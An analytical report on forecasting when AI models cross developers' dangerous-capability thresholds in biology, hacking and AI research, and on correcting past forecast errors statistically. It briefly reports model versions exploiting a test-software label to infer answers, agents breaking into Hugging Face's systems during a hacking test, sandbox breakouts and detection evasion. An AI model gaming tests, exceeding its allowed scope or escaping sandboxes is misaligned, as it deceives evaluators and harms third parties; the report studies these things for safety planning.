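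| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

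Small differences in wording change what a forecaster has to predict. For known weapons, OpenAI's threshold covers only creating one, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. OpenAI also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021.

The companies use different methods to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs several tests for each threshold and gives most of them an "indicative threshold", often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Passing the tests informs a rating but doesn't settle it. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, so it relies on written arguments that draw on all the evidence.

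No threshold consists of a single skill. In this table, judgement means decisions whose results nobody can check quickly.

| Threshold | Knowledge | Troubleshooting | Long autonomous work | Physical skill | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapon, made by a novice | From AI | From AI, using what the novice reports | Little | The novice must learn it | Some |
| New weapon, made by a skilled team | From AI and the team | Mostly from the team | Some | The team already has it | A great deal |
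| Critical hacking | From AI | From AI | A great deal | None | Some, mainly in avoiding detection |
| Research engineering assistant | From AI | From AI | Some | None | Little |
| Fully automated AI research | From AI | From AI | A great deal | None | A great deal |

If a threshold requires several components, it is reached only when the last one arrives. Suppose AI has enough knowledge to help a novice in 2025, can troubleshoot in 2026, and can make up for the novice's lack of practice in 2029. A forecaster who predicted the last two dates correctly but expected the knowledge in 2030 would be off by five years on the knowledge test but only one year on the threshold. An error in forecasting test results therefore produces an equally large error in forecasting the threshold only when knowledge is the last component to arrive. The real relationship is looser, because better advice may help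 a novice do more despite a lack of practical skill.

### Biology

OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of laboratory skill, especially in troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's scores on four tests of these skills.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
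|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

All four are knowledge benchmarks, and the first is the virology exam that experts expected AI to master only after 2030. OpenAI trains the model to decline dangerous questions, so it counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating what the model knows. This adjustment has the largest effect on the tacit knowledge test, where it added 16 refusals to the model's 38 correct answers. Without those 16 questions, the model got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is still above the line.

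Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated it High "precautionarily". OpenAI added that further studies of people working in laboratories might change the rating.

Active Site's randomised trial, published in early 2026, is much closer to what the threshold describes. The reported success rates imply that four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

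A standard calculation on these counts gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 10 percentage points fewer successes to 7 points more. As a ratio, the interval runs from about a fifth of the success rate without AI to almost three times that rate.

Before the results came out, the median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 8 percentage points (superforecasters), 10 points (virologists) or 15 points (all 77 forecasters), all above the interval for the difference. The same forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2, 1.3 and 2.3 respectively, all inside the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that the forecasters expected too many novices to succeed, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubles a low success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an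 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial also differs from the threshold in its tasks and participants. It covered three core tasks rather than the whole process of making a weapon, so success at them would overstate a novice's ability. But OpenAI's threshold covers anyone with a basic technical background, who might do better than a complete beginner. The participants also used models from the summer of 2025, more than a year older than Astra. Such trials will usually be out of date because companies release new models faster than researchers can recruit novices, train them and publish the results.

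The forecasts of this trial are still the closest guide to when AI will actually enable novices to make a known weapon, and they were too high. The trial is a good match for the kind of task the threshold describes, but it had only nine successes, so it is a weak basis for estimating how much to correct such forecasts.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. It already has the physical skill that novices lack, so a trial with novices is a poor guide to how much AI could help it.

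OpenAI tests this level mainly by asking models to predict the results of real experiments, many of them unpublished. It gives scores for both Astra and its previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three of its four current tests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Prediction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
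| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter different mammals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra missed the threshold on the fourth test too. These tests have fixed answers, but a model can't run experiments to check its predictions while it works, and scores rose little between the two models. We can't tell from that alone whether forecasts would be too high or too low. The thresholds are also uncertain, since OpenAI calls them preliminary and based the last two in the table partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

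Such scores can be misleading, as an older test of the same ability shows. For each problem, the model had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Choosing one at random should have scored about 20%, but Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software. OpenAI has retired the test.

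No scored forecast covers anything close to the threshold for new weapons. Developing such weapons depends heavily on scientific judgement, and there is hardly any record of whether forecasts overestimate or underestimate AI progress in that skill.

### Hacking

Hacking is clearly agentic because it takes many steps with tools. But it is also largely verifiable, since one can check whether a program crashed or whether an attack opened the protected file.

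Scores have risen as fast as they did on the exams that surprised forecasters. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 family of models High in hacking on 9 July, when it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The Astra card followed eight weeks later.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 program files function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
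| Breaking out of restricted software environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks with several stages, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Irregular, a security company, ran the last two tests. The median forecast for Cybench was well below the result, and forecasters could underestimate this kind of progress again.

OpenAI also had its own experts watch Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could step in for safety and confirm the results, but they could not offer ideas or warn the model about dead ends. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, using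 previously unknown flaws.

Researchers can test this real-world ability almost directly, because the browser is the one people use and no volunteer has to learn laboratory technique first. It is also harder for memory to inflate the result, because researchers can build tests from recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but on one problem it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another from its training. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

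Some parts of an attack give slower feedback. An intruder trying to avoid detection may not learn for days that a defender has noticed something, and often can't try again. In Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra's average success rate was 52% at avoiding detection, compared with 100% both at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated attacks on networks. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a target with every available protection, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

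The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. After the laboratory attacks and the benchmark results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. A stricter reader of Irregular's results might have waited before concluding this. Forecasts of this rating therefore depend partly on how OpenAI interprets "many".

The Cybench forecasts are a good guide for finding and exploiting flaws, as are the 2026 forecasts of time horizons, which were also mostly too low. Both sets of forecasts are a less certain guide to whole campaigns against defenders who watch and respond.

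### AI research

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research describes an engineer, and its Critical threshold describes a scientist. To assess the High threshold, OpenAI uses tasks such as writing faster code for its own chips, speeding up the training of a small model and competing in machine learning contests. The most realistic test contains 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%), which OpenAI still considers too low for the High level.

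In nearly all these tasks, OpenAI has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. A few come closer to testing research judgement, because the model has to notice misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. None requires the model to decide which experiment is worth the computing power.

The importance of that choice depends on how large a speed-up the threshold requires. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The same project then takes 46% of the original time (40% for everything else and 6% for engineering), so the team works 2.2 times as fast, although people still choose every experiment. To work five times as fast, the team would have to finish in 20% of the original time, which faster engineering alone can't achieve because the other work still takes 40%.

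The second way to reach Anthropic's threshold is to double the pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold increase. AI that only writes code could conceivably double the pace, but a fivefold increase almost certainly requires AI that also takes over much of the planning. Even doubling the pace is harder than this suggests because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on things such as computing power.

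Anthropic may already be close to a doubling, based on METR's October estimate of 1.9, but its policy sets further conditions. The baseline must be the fastest progress Anthropic saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to research. METR's baseline ran until October 2025, by which time many researchers were already coding with AI. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

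The closest record for the engineering part is the 2026 forecasts of time horizons, which suggests that forecast dates for an engineering assistant will tend to be too late. The match is imperfect because OpenAI's threshold concerns the effect on its researchers, and forecasters badly overestimated how much time early-2025 tools would save experienced programmers. For choosing what to study, METR's few judgement tasks provide a first measurement, but there is no scored forecast. Past errors on exams or coding give a planner no good reason to shift a forecast of fully automated research in either direction.

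### When safeguards start and when the ability arrives

A company may start safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than wait for proof. In that case, the timing could depend on test scores, even if real harm depends on something much harder. A forecaster predicting when safeguards will start should then use the record of forecast errors on knowledge tests, whether or not the threshold mentions novices or laboratories.

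The clearest case is Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and it estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being watched. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

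In hacking, the precaution and the finding came less than a month apart, and the same record of forecast errors can be used for both. By at least one measure, the precaution was not early, because before August OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

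The gap in biology is much longer. Epoch AI recorded a rise to High by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's rating was still a precaution in September 2026. It may remain a precaution for years, because nobody can let novices try to make a real weapon, and even a test with a safe substitute takes months. Exam forecasts are the better guide to when biological safeguards start, and the virology forecast was years too late. A planner who used the laboratory trial to correct that date would expect safeguards to start later than they do.

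Scores alone do not determine when OpenAI rates a model High, however. In April 2025, o3's virology score was well above the indicative threshold that OpenAI now uses, but the company rated the model below High. A High rating came several months later.

Companies can also change the threshold after people have made their forecasts. Anthropic once had a threshold for AI that could keep itself running and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, it decided that this ability did not need stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered, and that reaching the threshold would lead to more testing instead. Someone could have forecast the test result correctly and still been wrong about the safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in April and July and its threshold for new weapons in May. OpenAI says it will revise its framework too.

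In AI research, safeguards may take effect long before models have the dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A model's general capability now triggers that report, even if the model is poor at choosing what to research. The heavier safeguards still depend on AI replacing the research staff or doubling the pace of progress. If Anthropic judges that pace mainly from benchmarks, as METR did, these safeguards could also start before AI can decide what is worth studying.

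## Whether one correction factor can cover both kinds of task

A planner who believes that past forecasts were too low can correct the next one by raising the forecast score or bringing the forecast date forward. The size of the correction depends heavily on the scale used to measure the past errors.

### Three ways to correct a forecast

The simplest correction adds a fixed number of percentage points:

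corrected score = forecast score + *c*

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points fails near the ends of the scale. In 2022 the forecast errors on MATH and MMLU averaged 24 points. Adding 24 to the AI 2025 survey's forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified gives 112%, which is above the maximum score. Subtracting 10 points from a forecast of 5% gives a negative score. The size of an improvement in points also depends on where it starts, since a five-point gain removes a tenth of a model's failures at 50% but half of them at 90%.

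A log-odds correction avoids impossible scores. The odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a score of 80% has odds of 4. The correction adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(corrected / (1 − corrected)) = ln(forecast / (1 − forecast)) + *d*

A shift of 1.1 triples the odds. It turns 5% into 14%, 50% into 75% and 90% into 96%.

For dates and time horizons, which have no ceiling, the natural correction uses the pace multiplier, *m*:

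corrected waiting time = forecast waiting time / *m*

There is some evidence that log-odds suit exams better than percentage points do. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. If the two sets of scores differed by a constant shift, a line through the six pairs would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentage points. But with so few models, the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1.

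No scale is fully satisfactory. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, where each extra degree is the same increase in heat. If so, one forecaster's error could be larger in log-odds and another's larger in months, and neither comparison would show who misjudged AI by more.

A corrected score also isn't enough to determine when a model will reach a given threshold. Suppose the best model scores 40% on a test, a forecaster expects 60% in a year, and safeguards must be ready when a model scores 95%. If the log-odds rise steadily, the forecast reaches 95% in 50 months. Adding a correction of 1.19 to the log-odds raises the one-year forecast to 83%. The score then reaches 95% in 20 months if the correction means faster progress every year, but in 32 months if it means an immediate jump followed by progress at the original forecast speed.

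The exam results show signs of both a jump and steady growth. The log-odds of the record MATH score rose by 2.6 in the first year of Steinhardt's contest and by only 0.8 in the second, while those of the record MMLU score rose by 1.0 and then 1.1. Measuring growth against training computation instead of time would not easily solve the problem, because Costa found both a public estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon for only seven of 62 models.

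### Applying the 2022 errors to 2025

One way to test a correction is to fit it to one set of forecasts and apply it to a later set. The calculation here is new, but it uses only published forecasts and results.

The 2022 MATH forecast was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, a difference of 1.94 in log-odds. The MMLU forecast was 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%, a difference of 0.45. The average difference is 1.19, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. The table shows the AI 2025 survey's median forecasts after that shift, leaving out RE-Bench because its scores can exceed 1.

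| Test | Median forecast | Forecast after shift | Result | Error before (points) | Error after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 15.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| *Average size* | | | | *10.1* | *14.0* |

The correction was fitted to exams, and it makes the forecasts worse on average. Among the agentic tests, it almost removes the error on Cybench and slightly reduces the error on OSWorld, but it doubles the error on SWE-bench Verified. It worsens the forecast most on FrontierMath, the only exam, where the uncorrected forecast was nearly perfect.

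The FrontierMath result depends on when people answered. Those who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median near 11%. The shift would have raised it to 29% and cut their error from about 30 points to 12. Those who answered afterwards had a median near 51%, which the shift would have raised to 77%, increasing their error from about 10 points to 37. The same correction therefore makes forecasts worse when people have already allowed for a surprise.

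The shift does no better within Steinhardt's own contest. It raises Hypermind's 2023 forecast for MATH from 64.1% to 85.5%, when the actual score was 69.6%, and its forecast for MMLU from 72.5% to 89.7%, when the actual score was 86.4%. The average error falls only from 9.7 points to 9.6. So the transfer to 2025 did not fail just because most of the later tests were agentic.

The correction is fairer and works better when the shift is averaged over all four tests. Using only MATH and MMLU, the contest's two large misses, inflates it. The forecasts for the two vision tests need shifts of +0.12 and −0.18, which lowers the average to 0.58. Applying that shift changes the 2025 forecasts to 93%, 74%, 73% and 54%, and their average error falls from 10.1 points to 8.4.

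This supports a single, moderate correction, but the support is fragile because the improvement depends on Cybench. Without that test, the smaller shift raises the average error from 6.8 points to 8.7.

### Corrections to the speed of progress

A similar calculation works for the pace at which time horizons grow. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours implies that the horizon would double every 5.2 months in 2026. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in the spring implies a doubling every 7.1 months. METR's November figure is 3.6 months. Dividing each forecast doubling time by 3.6 gives the first two multipliers in the table. The third is the estimate AI Futures Project published in February for *AI 2027*.

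| Forecast | Implied doubling time | Pace multiplier | Corrected date for an ability forecast in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 50% horizon | 5.2 months | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Expert panel, 80% horizon | 7.1 months | 2.0 | 12 months |
| *AI 2027*, many measures | None | 0.65 | 37 months |

The corrected dates differ by up to two years, but the multipliers do not measure the same thing. The *AI 2027* figure covers 2025 and includes computing power and company valuations. It also compares actual progress with a scenario that was faster than its authors expected, while the other two multipliers compare it with median forecasts. People with similar views could therefore get a low multiplier from the scenario and high ones from the medians.

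Cotra and the panel also forecast horizons at different success rates. METR says the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, which is why 3.6 months is used for both. If the 80% horizon in November was instead between 4 and 7 hours, as the ratios for earlier models suggest, the panel's multiplier is between 1.4 and 2.3.

Changes in METR's tasks can create an apparent forecast error too. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original suite and on the one it introduced in January 2026. A model that was one doubling ahead of another on the original suite was about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast that was exactly right on the original suite would therefore seem to need a multiplier of 1.2. Cotra's starting figure came from the original suite. If the November tasks widen the gaps between models by the same factor,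 her multiplier falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

Still, correcting the pace is safer than correcting the horizon itself, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed doubling times far less than horizons. A 10% change in the doubling time would leave Cotra's multiplier between about 1.3 and 1.6.

The multipliers also don't necessarily show that progress accelerated after people made their forecasts. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days using models released since 2023, but 89 days using those released since 2024. The second figure, about 2.9 months, is shorter than the 3.6 months reported in November, so the panel could have forecast faster growth from a trend METR had already published.

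Forecasters can make that correction themselves. In April 2026, two forecasters at AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. The actual figure was 3.6 months, so the old estimate was too long by a factor of 1.5, and the new ones by factors of only 1.1 and 1.25. A planner who applied the old factor to the new estimates would correct for the same error twice and expect a doubling every 2.6 to 2.9 months.

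Other groups change their views more slowly. Over nine months, the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 by 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.4. A correction fitted to a group that seldom updates may stay useful for longer, but the planner still has to check whether the group has changed its views since the correction was fitted.

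#### One scenario with several multipliers

Even a single scenario can need different corrections at the same time. In February, AI Futures Project judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind what the *AI 2027* scenario had forecast. Nine months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They judged this to be five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

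A planner who applied the February multiplier of 0.65 would have moved the scenario's dates later, shortly before its authors moved their forecasts earlier. Nobody yet knows which dates are right, but the multiplier described progress up to the end of 2025, and its authors no longer treat it as a guide to 2027.

On time horizons, though, the scenario now looks much too fast. AI Futures Project wrote that a typical run of the forecasting model behind it reached an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The November results imply a horizon nearer 4 to 7 hours, more than four doublings short. The same measure had been almost exactly on pace in 2025. In the forecast, each doubling takes less time than the last, so a multiplier fitted to the slow early part could not correct the fast later part.

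Multipliers also differ between a cause and its effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That improvement comes partly from better algorithms and partly from computing power, so if AI caused the doubling through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

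Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these two inputs equal weight, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises her guess for the labour speed-up to about 10 times because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

These figures rest on strong assumptions, and the exact numbers matter less here than the structure of the argument. Under the square rule, someone who underestimated the speed-up in algorithms by a factor of 1.5 underestimated the speed-up in labour by a factor of 2.25. Companies define some thresholds for AI research by how much help researchers get and others by the overall pace of progress, so a correction factor that was exactly right for one kind of threshold would be wrong for the other.

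### Sharing information between categories

A planner does not have to choose between one correction for everything and a separate one for each kind of task. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each category's average error towards the overall average:

correction = *w* × category average + (1 − *w*) × overall average

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*² / *t*²)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts in the category, *s* is the standard deviation of errors within a category, and *t* is the spread of the true biases between categories. The estimate for a category stays close to the category's own average when the category has many forecasts, and moves toward the overall average when it has few or when its errors are widely scattered. If the categories are very different, *t* is large and all the estimates move less.

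Eight of the errors already described make a small example. On exams, the log-odds errors are 1.94 and 0.45 for Hypermind's 2022 forecasts, 0.25 and 0.88 for its 2023 forecasts, and 0.03 for FrontierMath. They average 0.71. On agentic tests, the errors are −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.03 for Cybench and 0.57 for OSWorld, and they average 0.35. The spread within the categories is about 0.77, and the average of the two category averages is 0.53.

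If the planner guesses that *t* is 0.4, the weight is 0.57 for exams and 0.44 for agentic tests, and the corrections become 0.63 and 0.45. A forecast of 50% would then rise to 65% on an exam and 61% on an agentic test. Without pooling, it would rise to 67% on an exam and 59% on an agentic test.

The value of *t* is a guess because two categories are too few to estimate it well. The averages differ by 0.36, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.57, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The usual estimate of *t* from these eight errors is zero, which would give exams and agentic tests the same correction. But eight errors are too few to detect a difference of this size, so forecasters may still have different biases on the two.

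The eight errors are also probably correlated, because they all come from two groups of forecasters. If errors within each category have a correlation of 0.5, the five exam errors carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and the three agentic errors about as much as 1.5. The corrections then move closer together, to 0.58 and 0.48.

The results used to score forecasts are just as concentrated. In Costa's collection of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from one METR programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Adding more forecasts of METR's horizon would increase the count without testing whether METR's tasks are typical.

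Partial pooling can be misleading for a category with no scored forecasts. The category's weight is then zero, so the formula gives it the overall average, an upward shift of 0.53. That makes sense only if the planner has no reason to think the new category differs from the others. The planner does have reasons to expect a difference for tasks that are hard to check, one being that it is difficult to train models on them.

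Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warns that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A planner should not assume that the overall average is the right correction for a forecast of research judgement.

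### The case for a single factor

Evidence beyond the eight errors also supports a single upward correction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own extrapolation of the trend, published in March 2025, was also too slow. If most groups err in the same direction, combining their errors gives a steadier estimate of the correction than dividing them into small categories.

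A shared pace is also possible, because METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, though at very different levels. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both double every 3.6 months, computer use will stay 19 to 24 months behind. One pace multiplier could then work for both fields, provided that forecasters start from the correct level in each.

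But in Todd's comparison, forecasts by leaders of AI companies need the opposite correction. The leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. That implies a pace multiplier between 1 and about 0.33. A single upward factor would make their forecasts worse, so the planner at least needs to know who made the forecast.

The shared pace is doubtful outside well-specified tasks. On OpenAI's internal work, the 50% horizon seems to have doubled about every five months. A forecast with Cotra's 5.2-month doubling time would have needed almost no correction there, but it would need a multiplier of 1.4 on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew so slowly that the same forecast would have needed a large correction in the other direction.

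### Shifting a threshold forecast or widening it

Suppose a planner has a median forecast of 24 months for a dangerous capability and only the three pace multipliers as a guide. The right average for multipliers is the geometric mean, here about 1.2, which would shorten the forecast to between 19 and 20 months. But the three values differ so much that the range within one standard error of that mean runs from about 0.9 to 1.7. That range includes 1, which would mean no correction.

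The spread of the multipliers is more informative than their average. It suggests an 80% interval from about half to about twice the forecast time, or 12 to 48 months for a 24-month forecast. Even this is probably too narrow, because three values are too few to estimate spread well and none comes from a forecast of a dangerous capability. A planner with a narrower interval has good reason to widen it, but much less reason to move the median.

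A modest upward correction is reasonable for thresholds that depend mostly on verifiable work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because forecasts of similar work were mostly too low. The correction should be smaller if the forecaster already knew about those errors. The forecast interval should also be wider for a whole attack on an alert defender.

New biological weapons and fully automated research have no comparable record of forecast errors, so a wider interval with no shift is the better choice for them. Separate correction factors for these thresholds would look more precise than a common one, but the planner would have to invent them.

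The choice of estimate is separate from the choice of when to have safeguards ready. Suppose each month of delay after the ability arrives has one cost, and each month of unneeded safeguards before it arrives has another. The planner minimises the expected cost by choosing the date that satisfies this rule:

chance that the ability arrives before that date = early cost / (early cost + late cost)

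If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the planner should accept a 50% chance of being late and aim for the median, 24 months. If being a month late is nine times as bad, the planner should accept only a 10% chance. With an 80% interval from 12 to 48 months, that means having safeguards ready in 12 months. The median forecast is still 24 months, because how bad it is to be late doesn't affect when the ability arrives.

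With a narrower interval of 18 to 32 months, the same costs would put the date at 18 months. Widening the interval therefore brings the safeguards forward by six months, even if forecasters are unbiased.

People sometimes shift a forecast "to be safe". If the planner halves the median to 12 months out of caution and then applies the rule with the same relative uncertainty, the date becomes six months. The planner has counted twice the harm of being late, and anyone who later scores the 12-month forecast will mistake that caution for a belief about how fast AI was improving.
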